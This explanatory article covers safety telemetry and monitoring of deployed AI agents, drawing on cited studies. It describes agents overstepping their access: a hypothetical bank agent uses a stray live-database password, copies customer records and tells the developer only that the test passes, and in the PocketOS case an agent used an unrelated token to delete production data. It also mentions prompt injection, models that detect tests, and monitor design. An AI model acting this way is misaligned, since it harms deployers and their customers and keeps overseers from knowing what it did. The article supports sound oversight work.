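# Privacy-preserving safety telemetry from deployed AI agents

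## What is safety telemetry from AI agents, and who wants it?

Safety telemetry from AI agents is data that running agents send out automatically and routinely about safety-related events, such as a command that a filter blocked or a password that an agent used without permission. Software companies have long collected telemetry on crashes and slow responses. People are interested in safety telemetry because they can see little of what AI systems do once deployed. Developers test models before release, but Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study from the US standards agency NIST, note that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings. They also note that a model can respond differently to the same input, and that some models have detected when they were being tested.

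An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (which runs typed commands), a browser or a database. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain, emphasizes the goal. An agent repeatedly chooses its own next step toward its goal and acts on real systems along the way, whereas an ordinary AI system handles a task, often in one or a few exchanges.

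A vendor is a company that supplies the model, the agent software, or both, and the deployer is the organisation that runs the agent on its own work and data. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and that developers had designed half of the downloaded agents to operate in unconstrained environments.

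### A coding agent at a bank

Suppose a developer at a bank asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in the payments software, and gives it access to a test database. The test needs realistic customer records, which the test database lacks. While searching the code, the agent finds a password for the live customer database in an old configuration file. It logs in and copies forty customer records into the test. No money moves, and the agent tells the developer only that the test now passes.

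Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. A coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent then searched the code, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

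Agents can do this because of how organisations hand out credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper on tying agents' credentials to hardware, identifies several kinds of failure in five documented incidents, and most of them apply to the bank. The agent can read secrets directly. Credentials authorise far more than the task requires and last far longer. The service the agent logs in to cannot tell the agent's actions from those of the person it works for, so the bank's own database would probably record an ordinary login. The paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

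An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or acted outside its authority, so the bank has had one. If a filter had stopped the login command before it ran, the bank would have had a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) instead uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, and events that could plausibly lead to harm are called "hazards". Under that definition, the bank may have had only a hazard, unless copying the records broke data-protection law. Two organisations using different definitions could therefore count the same events honestly and publish different totals.

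### What a trace gives away

A trace is the full record of an agent's run: prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a deployer can turn on tracing that links each prompt to the model requests and tool runs it triggered. Pustozerova and colleagues want organisations to record much more, including the model's reasoning, every read and write of data, the arguments of each tool call, the identity the agent acted under and the authentication tokens it used.

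Most of this data comes from the agent's tools rather than from anything a person typed. Xia and Park (2026) explain in *SlotGuard* that the agent appends each tool's output to the conversation so that the model can read it, and the conversation then goes to the vendor that hosts the model. In one of their examples, the file path /Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf alone reveals a user, an organisation, a department and what looks like a planned dismissal. In another, a routine command that lists running programs printed an access key for a cloud AI service, and the key stayed in the conversation for later turns.

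At the bank, the trace from repairing one test would contain parts of the payments code, the live database's password and the details of forty customers. It might also name clients, or mention unreleased products that programmers discussed in their comments.

Removing sensitive details from the data sent to a model is difficult because the model needs them to do its work. When Xia and Park replaced these details with generic labels, success on 200 test tasks fell from at least 93.5% to 2.5% for each of four models. Their own method, which substitutes realistic stand-ins, kept success between 89.5% and 100%, though on synthetic tasks. Safety telemetry could omit far more detail than the data these models worked from, since no model has to complete a task with it.

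### Telemetry, logs, reports and evaluations

People often use "monitoring data" for four records that differ in when they arise and who ends up with them.

| Record | When it arises | Who usually holds it | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Continuously, while agents run | The vendor or a monitoring service | A daily count of logins with credentials outside the task |
| Audit log | Continuously, while agents run | The deployer | Every command the agent ran, on the bank's own servers |
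| Incident report | After an event that someone noticed | A regulator or industry body | A written account of the copied records |
| Evaluation | Before release | The vendor | A test of whether the model uses passwords it finds |

Telemetry and audit logs are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the same software can produce both. The difference is whether the data leaves the deployer. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring tools, offers add-ons for popular coding agents that by default send only the model's name, the amount of text processed, tool names and timing. Prompts and tool results stay on the local machine unless the deployer opts in. The coding agent Cline likewise leaves code, file contents and prompts out of its telemetry, except when the customer uses Cline's own model service. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Data usage* page described two separate data streams from Claude Code.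 One carried prompts and outputs, which have to be sent for the model to run, and the other carried operational measurements of latency, reliability and usage patterns.

This kind of telemetry exists to keep a product working. It would probably show that the bank's agent called a tool, that the call took a normal amount of time, and that nothing failed. Safety telemetry would need another field to mark the credential as not belonging to the task, and the bank would need a way to determine when to set it.

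Audit logs are detailed, but they stay with the organisation that keeps them. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it does not specify fields for tool calls or for what an agent writes to its memory. They also warn that six months may pass before anyone recognises a compromise that develops slowly.

An incident report depends on somebody noticing the incident. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes such reports as reactive and one-directional, in that a defined event triggers a notice to an authority. The Forum would leave near misses mainly to voluntary sharing, partly because broad mandatory triggers could produce so many reports that serious cases get overlooked. At the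 bank, the developer saw a passing test, so nothing would trigger a report.

An evaluation could show before release that a model tends to use passwords it comes across. The incident rate also depends on how many passwords are left in the code of real banks, which the evaluation would not measure.

### Three flows, and the fears attached to each

The shortest route for telemetry is from the deployer to the vendor. A vendor that hosts the model receives the prompts anyway, so the argument is mostly over what it may keep, read and use. Anthropic, for example, does not train its generative models on the code or prompts that commercial customers send to Claude Code. Some vendors offer approved customers zero data retention, a promise to keep nothing once the model has answered. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali explains that vendors want to see more so they can prevent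 misuse and investigate failures. Rao and colleagues add that signals from real use can improve safeguards, later models and pre-release tests. The bank's vendor would like to know whether its model often uses stray passwords, and whether the newest version does so more than the previous one.

The bank worries first about leaks. Xia and Park cite a fault in ChatGPT that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. A leaked trace could contain working credentials. The bank also worries about liability, since the vendor and deployer may end up in a dispute over damage, and the trace would be evidence.

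Employees' privacy is also at stake, because a record of what an agent did shows what an employee asked for and when. Uber collects agent sessions from company laptops. *ADR* (2026), which describes the system, reports that Uber keeps the sessions for 13 months, removes secrets where it can, and lets only security personnel view them. These safeguards are for an employer monitoring its own workforce. If the same records went to a vendor, employees would have to trust a second company's rules as well.

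This flow hardly exists for some deployers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and Matias and Zhang argue that its developer then has trouble observing incidents at all. They therefore want reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain.

The second flow goes from vendors or deployers to regulators. Regulators need to know which failures are spreading across companies, how severe they are, and whether anyone has fixed them, more than they need details such as one bank's password file. In the United States, the nonprofit Future Society has called for a national AI incident database like those for aviation and medical devices. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists several research groups that back the idea. In July 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced an AI Incident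 Reporting Act, which PYMNTS described as covering high-risk incidents.

Senders fear penalties, lawsuits and the loss of trade secrets. Some also face legal obstacles. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that an attacker could provoke an incident at a company with a duty to report, so that the report discloses confidential information. They also expect concern about intellectual property to lead to under-reporting, and cite the difficulty of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

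Companies also exchange information so that they don't each have to discover the same fault on their own. Six developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) do this through the Frontier Model Forum under a March 2025 agreement. The agreement, which includes no banks, covers vulnerabilities, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says it has led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures.

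In August 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a wider scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The motive, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), is that organisations investigate such events internally and don't share what they learn. Under the draft, described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send a confidential first report within four business days and preserve the prompts, traces, permissions and credentials involved. They would report unauthorised access to third parties' systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses. The bank's agent stayed inside the bank, so reporting its case would depend on whether copying customer records into a test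 counts as a breach.

SAFE has no safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will use a report to punish the company that made it. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies. This is weak evidence that companies are willing to report, because Soriano was promoting the draft and nobody had yet had to report anything under it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have shared information for more than a year, warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear penalties, competitive disadvantage or liability.

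### The data that explains a failure

Suppose the bank does discover the login, which could have several causes. The developer may have told the agent to get the test passing by any means. A file the agent read may have contained planted instructions, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. The model may treat any password it can read as one it is allowed to use, or the agent software may have lacked a check. Each cause needs a different fix, often by a different party.

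Telling them apart requires the prompt, the contents of the files and the model's reasoning, which are what the bank least wants to hand over. Ezell and colleagues set out which information helps identify faults in the system's design, in its circumstances and in how the agent processed what it saw. Reasoning traces and records of the model's actions help with all three. Existing public databases, which rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, seldom contain either. The public advisories on EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a malicious email extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, described what had happened but left out the material that would explain why the assistant complied.

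The PocketOS incident shows the same gap. The OECD entry attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, while according to the article in the AI Incident Database, the agent decided to fix a credential problem without asking. These are not quite the same failure, and an outsider without the trace has no good way to tell which account is right. Even the trace might not settle it, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge.

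The conflict is milder for other purposes. Counting how often agents use credentials from outside their task requires an agreed definition and a number, but no customer names. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence an organisation should log from the part it should disclose, and consider what to disclose an open research question. Ezell and colleagues suggest including a redacted log in the incident report and storing the complete one for an investigator who asks for it, though at the bank someone would first need a reason to ask.

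## What could an agent report without exposing prompts or code?

After each safety-related event, the software around an agent could send a short record in which every field takes its value from a fixed list. This would keep out the customer names, file paths and passwords that free text can contain. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise recommend that standardised incident reports use coarse categories and avoid narrative.

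### The bank's trace as a record

The trace from the bank would contain roughly this:

1. The developer's request, which names the failing test.
2. A test run and its error message, with lines of the payments code.
3. A search through the code, and the text of the old configuration file, including the live database's password.
4. The login command, the database query and the forty customer records that came back.
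5. The edited test, which now contains those records.
6. The agent's closing message that the test passes.

The bank could turn this into a record on its own machines before sending anything. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Messy Middle*, built a prototype that assembles records of coding agents' work locally, without forwarding prompts to an outside collector. They ran it for 93 days, over 51 sessions with four agents. Their records covered cost, timing and retries, but the same approach could be used for safety records.

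| Field | What the bank could send | What would stay at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Event category | Used a credential from outside the task | The password and the file that held it |
| Severity | Moderate: personal data copied inside the company | The forty customers' details |
| Model and software version | Base model and agent release | The names of the bank's own configurations |
| Class of tool | General-purpose tool that can change things | The commands |
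| Permission level | Had write access to test data, used access to live data | Account and database names |
| Degree of autonomy | Many steps without a pause | What the steps were |
| Human approval | None for the login | The developer's identity |
| Outcome | Task finished; copied data still in place | The edited test |
| Time | The week | The exact second |

With many such records, an analyst could count these logins and compare them across models, tools and levels of supervision. The record would not show why the agent logged in, because that evidence stays in the trace. The bank could add a field for the probable cause, but someone there would have to judge the cause from the trace, and the recipient could not check that judgement. To tell whether another company's agent had failed in the same way, the recipient would need a finding fingerprint, a short code computed from the features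 of a fault.

### What each field is worth, and what it can leak

The event category is probably the most useful field and the hardest to fill in. Logs contain low-level events, such as a click on one region of a web page, and software has to translate them into meaningful ones, such as a click on the "approve" button. Pustozerova and colleagues call this difference the semantic gap. The bank's log would show an ordinary database login. To flag it, the bank would need a rule, such as one that treats any credential it did not issue to the agent as outside the task. Common categories reveal little about which company sent the report, but a rare one, such as an error in steering a drone, could narrow the source to a handful of companies.

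A severity grade lets an analyst distinguish a copied test record from a deleted database. The deployer would usually assign the grade, and has a reason to choose a low one. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for AI incidents, so companies could differ in how they grade incidents as well as in how they define them. Severe events are the easiest to trace to a company because they tend to become public. For example, anyone who had read about PocketOS would recognise a record of a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in April 2026.

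A vendor needs the model and software version to tell whether a new release made a fault more or less common, but the reported version can be wrong. Hou and colleagues sent 60 requests through a gateway, a relay between the agent and the models. The gateway attributed all 60 to MiniMax-M2.7, the model it had chosen, while the agent's log listed Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model the agent had requested. A vendor relying on the agent's log would have blamed the wrong model. An exact version also helps attackers find companies that have not installed a fix, and a custom model's name may reveal an unannounced project.

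An agent could report the class of its tools using the scheme in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. The scheme distinguishes perception tools, which read data, from reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. It also separates narrow tools, such as one that only sends cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as a web browser. An analyst could see from the class whether an agent had the means to do damage. The class is much safer to share than the tool's name, which may identify an internal system.

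Permission level helps an analyst distinguish an agent that exceeded its access from one that was given too much. It should include whose account the agent used, because an agent acting as the developer has all of the developer's permissions. Sharing this information is risky because an attacker could use a series of records showing wide permissions at one company to choose it as a target.

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy that an agent's design allows from the autonomy it had during the incident. An analyst needs both, because the same agent can ask before every command at one company and run unattended at another. Stein notes that the level of autonomy depends on settings rather than tools, and that Claude Code has a mode that skips permission requests. Matias and Zhang want rules on AI risk to account for autonomy, deployment context and tool use. Reporting autonomy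 reveals relatively little, mainly how closely a company supervises its agents.

If a person approved the harmful step, oversight existed but failed. The field can't show whether that person understood the command, and in a small team it may reveal who approved it. Hou and colleagues propose several safeguards for records of developers' work, including opt-in collection, a minimum group size for any reported figure and a ban on using the data to rank individuals.

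The outcome needs separate entries for the task's result and any harm, since the bank's agent completed its task but mishandled customer data while doing so. Even the task's result is hard to obtain. None of the sources that Hou and colleagues examined recorded whether a session led to an accepted change, and a developer may commit the code hours after the session ends. Harm can take even longer to appear, so the bank might have to amend its record. The bank's lawyers may also not want to send an entry such as "personal data copied", because it is close to an admission.

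Exact times would let an analyst see that a fault had appeared at a dozen companies within an hour of a model update. But Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity, like those in incident reports, could help an outsider identify the user. Reporting only the week reduces that risk and still allows comparisons between releases, but analysts can no longer link a fault to a particular hour.

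Nine coarse fields can together describe an event precisely. If they allow 8 event categories, 4 severity levels, 20 versions, 6 tool classes, 4 permission levels, 4 autonomy levels, 3 answers on approval, 5 outcomes and 52 weeks, there are about 48 million possible records. Most real events would fall into a few common combinations, but an unusual event might well be the only one with its combination, and regulators often most want to hear about unusual events. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that rare combinations either identify the company or disappear when the publisher suppresses small groups or adds noise.

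One remedy is to publish only small tables, such as counts of events by category and model version. But analysts then can't tell whether severe failures cluster where agents have wide permissions and nobody approves their steps. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attack on published totals. If a category's total is published only once it reaches ten reports, a competitor could file nine false ones and learn that a real report has arrived when the total appears.

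### What 23 experts want recorded

Pustozerova and colleagues published a list of 17 elements in September 2026. They meant it for investigators of attacks on agents, who need far more than nine fields, but they say that the description of the agent could also be used for safety incidents like the bank's. Two editors compiled the list from the contributions of 23 experts, who each wrote about their own specialism and did not necessarily endorse the rest. The list is therefore closer to a collection of everything that might help than to an agreed minimum, and the paper leaves open which elements should be mandatory.

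Which elements could leave a company depends largely on the nature of the data.

| Element | Could it leave as an aggregate? |
|---|---|
| Autonomy by design; autonomy in effect | Yes, as the share of runs at each level |
| Available tools | Yes, by class; names and versions can identify a company |
| Orchestration protocols (how agents coordinate) | Yes, as counts of each standard protocol |
| Multi-agent architecture, as designed and as used | Partly: the number of agents, but not what each does for the business |
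| Trust boundaries | Partly: whether the agent crossed one |
| Tools used | Partly: calls by class; arguments and responses are content |
| Interaction with the operating system | Partly: the type of action; commands and file paths are content |
| Agent identity | Partly: whether it used a person's account or its own |
| Delegation chain | Partly: its length, and whether a person or an agent began it |
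| Origin of data | Partly: the type of source, such as a web page or internal file |
| Data read and written | Partly: the amount; the data is content |
| Messages with the user; reasoning; messages between agents | No, these are content |
| Authentication tokens | No, these may be working secrets |

### Capability inventories

Before anything goes wrong, a vendor or regulator might also want to know what deployed agents could do. A capability inventory lists the tools, permissions and data available to them. For the bank's coding agent, it might include a shell, a file editor, a code search tool and write access to the test database, with a version number for each piece of software.

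Such a list resembles a software bill of materials, which names the components inside a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, companies can check their lists to see whether they use it. They could check an agent's inventory in the same way if a database connector turned out to leak passwords.

Permissions make an agent's inventory harder to compile. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the tools available to an agent from those it uses, and compare agents to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they need. By contrast, a list generated from the settings of the bank's agent would show too little access. It would include only the test database, although the agent could also reach the live one with an old password. To complete the inventory, the bank would have to search its own files for stray credentials. It would also have to find agents it never approved, since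 Rao and colleagues report that employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts.

A few unusual tools can be enough to identify a company. If 5% of 10,000 companies use one tool, 2% use a second and 1% use a third, and they choose independently, the expected number using all three is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.1. A company that did use all three would probably be the only one. The true number would be higher because real choices are not independent; banks, for example, tend to buy similar software. But some tools considerably reduce the number of possible companies on their own. Stein found that more than 80% of recorded downloads of a connector for placing financial trades were in Cyprus. Someone who recognised a company by two or three such tools would learn everything else on its list.

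The list would also help an attacker choose a target. As Stein explains, an agent with access to the open web is more likely to encounter malicious instructions, and it can act on them only if it has a tool to do so. The list would reveal which companies run agents with both web access and such a tool. It would be safer for the deployer to keep the full list and share only counts by class. When someone finds a flaw, the vendor can announce the affected tool and leave each deployer to check its own list, but the vendor won't know how many customers are exposed unless they reply.

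### The UK study of 177,000 public tools

Stein compiled an inventory of agent tools from public sites, without asking deployers for anything. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and developers publish them in packages called MCP servers. Stein found 73,338 possible servers on the code-hosting site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then removed duplicates, servers with no stars from users, and entries that a language model judged not to be real MCP servers or that lacked clearly defined tools. The remaining 19,388 servers offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

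A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then classified the tools. To check the classifications, 14 people each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Agreement on whether servers gave narrow or general access was lower, at 72% among six people, so figures that depend on that distinction are less reliable.

Stein measured use by monthly downloads from two large software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Over the 16 months, the share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% to 65%, and the share going to general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. Matias and Zhang seem to rely on the 50% figure when they describe half of downloaded agents as designed for unconstrained environments, but Stein counted tools, and one agent may use many. Software development and IT accounted for 67%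 of the tools and 90% of server downloads.

Stein's institute used the data to track servers with payment tools in a trial with UK financial authorities, who wanted early signs of agents moving money. The number of these servers grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. No bank had to reveal which tools it used.

An outside researcher can tell from a download only that someone installed a server, not whether an agent ever called the tools, what permissions it had or whether anyone supervised it. Stein's method also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. It misses private tools, such as the bank's internal systems, as well as copies that companies host themselves and connectors built into chatbots. A general-purpose tool reveals little about what it is used for, since a shell can repair a test or delete a database. Stein expects tool counts to grow less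 informative if general-purpose tools keep becoming more common, and to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

### Common formats

Records from different companies can be added up only if their fields mean the same thing. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for telemetry fields so that monitoring products from different suppliers can read them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, with each span recording one operation. It treats instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive, and software that follows it should not capture them unless the user opts in. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in and carry a warning about sensitive information.

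For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the telemetry. This would let the bank include a reference to the trace in its record and decide later whether to let an investigator open the trace. OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to write such references.

Even without prompts and code, the remaining fields can still leak private information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes a name and a free-text description for each agent, and specifies that a custom model should have a more specific name than its base model. If a bank named an agent after a planned merger, reporting that name would reveal the merger. OpenTelemetry's *MCP*, which lists fields for the Model Context Protocol, includes a customer database's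 schema and a path in a user's home directory among its example resource addresses.

These conventions, like vendors' product telemetry, suit debugging better than safety analysis. The conventions define no tool-call fields for severity, permission level or human approval, and their suggested tool types mostly describe where a tool runs. A company can add its own fields, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

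The generative AI conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the move happened in June 2026, and on 21 August the new repository had no official release and still listed the conventions' status as "Development".

Agreement on names wouldn't settle what to measure, which is a harder problem. Rao and colleagues' NIST report of March 2026 drew on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and its large-scale effects. Participants complained of a lack of trusted standards, and one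 said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The report lists such difficulties but doesn't propose a set of fields. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, before most of the growth in tools that Stein measured, but OpenTelemetry's conventions remain unfinished, which suggests that the complaint still holds.

Part of the difficulty is that agents do many kinds of work. One participant told NIST that each use case has its own logic for generating metrics, which makes shared monitoring tools hard to build. The bank might count any login with a credential it had not issued to the agent, while a hospital might count only logins that opened a patient's file. Both could report their totals under "used a credential from outside the task", so anyone comparing them would need to know which rule each had applied.

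## How often do deployed agents go wrong, and how would anyone measure it?

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by a measure of use, such as sessions, tool calls, hours of agent work or tasks. A count alone mostly reflects how widely people use a product. An agent with ten million users can have more incidents than one with ten thousand and still be safer. The choice of measure can also change which product looks safer.

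### Choosing what to divide by

Suppose agent A handles short requests and agent B handles longer projects. In a month, A runs 1 million sessions, each with one task, ten tool calls and two minutes of work, and has 20 incidents. B runs 100,000 sessions, each with five tasks, 200 tool calls and an hour of work, and has 10 incidents.

| Denominator | Agent A | Agent B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
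| Sessions | 2 per 100,000 | 10 per 100,000 | A, by a factor of 5 |
| Tasks | 2 per 100,000 | 2 per 100,000 | Neither |
| Tool calls | 2 per million | 0.5 per million | B, by a factor of 4 |
| Hours of agent work | 6 per 10,000 | 1 per 10,000 | B, by a factor of 6 |

Either vendor could publish an accurate figure that makes its own product look safer. A company choosing between the two would probably want the rate per task, because it has a certain amount of work to do. But tasks vary in size, and logs often don't show where one ends and the next begins.

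Hours are easier to record, but a rate per hour can change even when the agent's behaviour doesn't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. A customer who switched it on could see incidents per hour more than double. The hours recorded may also be the user's rather than the agent's. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that probably includes time when the agent is waiting for them to read or type.

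Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it makes the product. But when other companies build agents on its models, Anthropic receives separate requests that it cannot reliably link into sessions, so it can only count tool calls.

A narrower denominator is the number of opportunities to go wrong, which for the bank would be the number of times an agent came across a stray password. If the bank removed some of those passwords from its files, its rate per session would fall but its rate per opportunity would not, because the model would be as likely as before to use any password it found. To measure the rate per opportunity, the bank would also have to log the times an agent saw a password and did not use it.

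### A large sample with no incident count

Anthropic's February 2026 study shows that a vendor can learn a lot about ordinary use without learning how often agents fail. It covered a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, as well as Claude Code sessions, with some analyses using 500,000 sessions each. Privacy limits prevented staff from inspecting the underlying records, so Claude classified them through Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising private data.

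About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73%, though this is an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. This figure indicates how often an agent has a chance to do something nobody can undo, but an irreversible action isn't in itself an incident. One of Anthropic's examples is emailing a customer.

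Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10, based on how much harm could follow if something went wrong, but did not record whether anything had. The riskiest groups of calls included attempts to plant hidden code that steals access keys. Anthropic suspects that many of these were security tests, but it could not distinguish tests from live use. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a rare failure at one company would not have appeared.

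Sampling by tool call also over-represents agents that make many calls. In the example above, B runs one session in eleven but would make up two-thirds of a random sample of tool calls.

User interruptions are an unreliable measure of near misses. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, partly because they more often let the agent run without approving each step. A count of interruptions would therefore rise as users gained experience, even if the agent became no more dangerous. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. Others happened because Claude was slow or the user already had enough help.

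Claude's own pauses are more relevant to the bank's problem. Of the times Claude Code stopped itself, 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access, as the bank's agent should have done. To find out how often agents ask when they lack access, Anthropic would also need to count the cases in which an agent found a password and used it without asking.

### What zero incidents can show

Suppose a vendor checks 30,000 sessions and finds no incidents. If sessions are independent and each has probability p of an incident, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^30,000, which is about 5% when p is 1 in 10,000. The vendor can therefore rule out rates above about 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n after n sessions without an incident.

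Uber's monitoring system processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day from over 7,200 laptops, according to *ADR*. At that volume, collecting 30,000 clean sessions would take three days, and the true rate could still be one incident a day. Lowering the upper limit on the incident rate to 1 in a million sessions would take 3 million clean sessions, or about 300 days.

The rule holds only if the vendor would have noticed every incident. If it notices only two in three, 30,000 sessions provide as much evidence as 20,000 with perfect detection, and the limit rises to about 1 in 6,700. The sessions also have to resemble the ones the vendor wants to know about. Sessions without incidents at a company with tidy code are weak evidence about a company whose old configuration files are full of passwords.

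Comparing two versions of an agent takes even more data. Suppose a new version halves the incident rate from 1 in 100,000 sessions to 1 in 200,000. With a million sessions on each version, the vendor would expect 10 incidents on the old one and 5 on the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 10 million sessions on each, the vendor would expect 100 and 50, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Few deployers have that many sessions, which is a good reason to pool their data, though noise added for privacy would raise the number of sessions needed.

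### When most alarms are false

Nobody can read 10 million sessions, so a vendor would have to use software to find likely incidents. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, those sessions contain 100 incidents. A detector that catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real, and a vendor that counted them all as incidents would publish a rate about 100 times too high.

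A formula can correct for this. Let q be the share of all sessions that the detector flags, s the share of incidents it catches, and f the share of harmless sessions it flags by mistake. The flagged sessions are a mixture of real incidents and mistakes:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 10,090 out of 10 million, or 0.001009. The formula gives (0.001009 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), which is about 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

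The formula becomes unreliable when incidents are much rarer than false alarms, because q and f are then almost equal and even a small error in f can exceed the difference between them. If the detector's real false-alarm rate were 0.11%, a vendor that believed it was 0.1% would estimate an incident rate about 12 times too high. If it were 0.09%, the estimate would be negative. Even if the vendor knew f exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance by about 200 in either direction, which is more than the 90 real incidents it flagged, so the estimated number of incidents could range from below zero to more than 300.

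The same detector would work well for a common fault. At a rate of 1 in 100, it would raise 90,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, and a small error in f would hardly change the estimate. If s and f were equal, the detector would be no better than guessing, and the formula would be undefined.

When incidents are rare, people have to check the alarms. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 10,090 flagged sessions, they would find about nine real incidents. The vendor could then estimate that there were between about 45 and 190 incidents in total, assuming it knew that the detector catches 90% of them. But the reviewers would be reading private traces, so the deployer would have to do the review itself or give someone else access to the traces.

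Uber can do this because it owns the traces. One language model screens each session, a second investigates the suspicious ones, and analysts review the remaining alerts. The analysts judged 34% of alerts real and malicious or harmful, 49% false, and 17% correct but not malicious. Most of that 17% came from Uber's own security testers. Many of the false alerts came from long, complicated sessions, such as analyses of large codebases.

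The system had looked better in testing. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, it raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless ones. That sample was too small to predict how many false alarms analysts would have to handle. By the rule of three, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%, which would mean more than 100 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions.

The detector caught 28 of the benchmark's 42 attacks. It caught all five attempts to bypass security controls but only one of five cases of permission abuse, the category closest to the bank's incident. Five cases are too few for a reliable percentage, but they suggest that no single value of s would suit every kind of incident. When Uber's researchers removed the first screening stage, the system caught about 80% of attacks but raised two false alarms. Two companies running the same detector at different settings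 would therefore publish different counts of the same events.

*ADR* gives the shares of true and false alerts but not the total number of alerts, so readers can't calculate an incident rate. The closest figure comes from a filter that Uber later added to stop passwords and keys in prompts from reaching the agent. It found 206 real credentials in hundreds of thousands of sessions, or about one per 500 to 5,000 sessions, with six false alarms. However, the filter checks prompts before the agent acts on them, so this figure mostly measures how often secrets appear in prompts rather than how often agents misuse them.

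### Replaying past work

A vendor can compare two models on identical work by replaying old tasks. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. Another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor then graded each ending for misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

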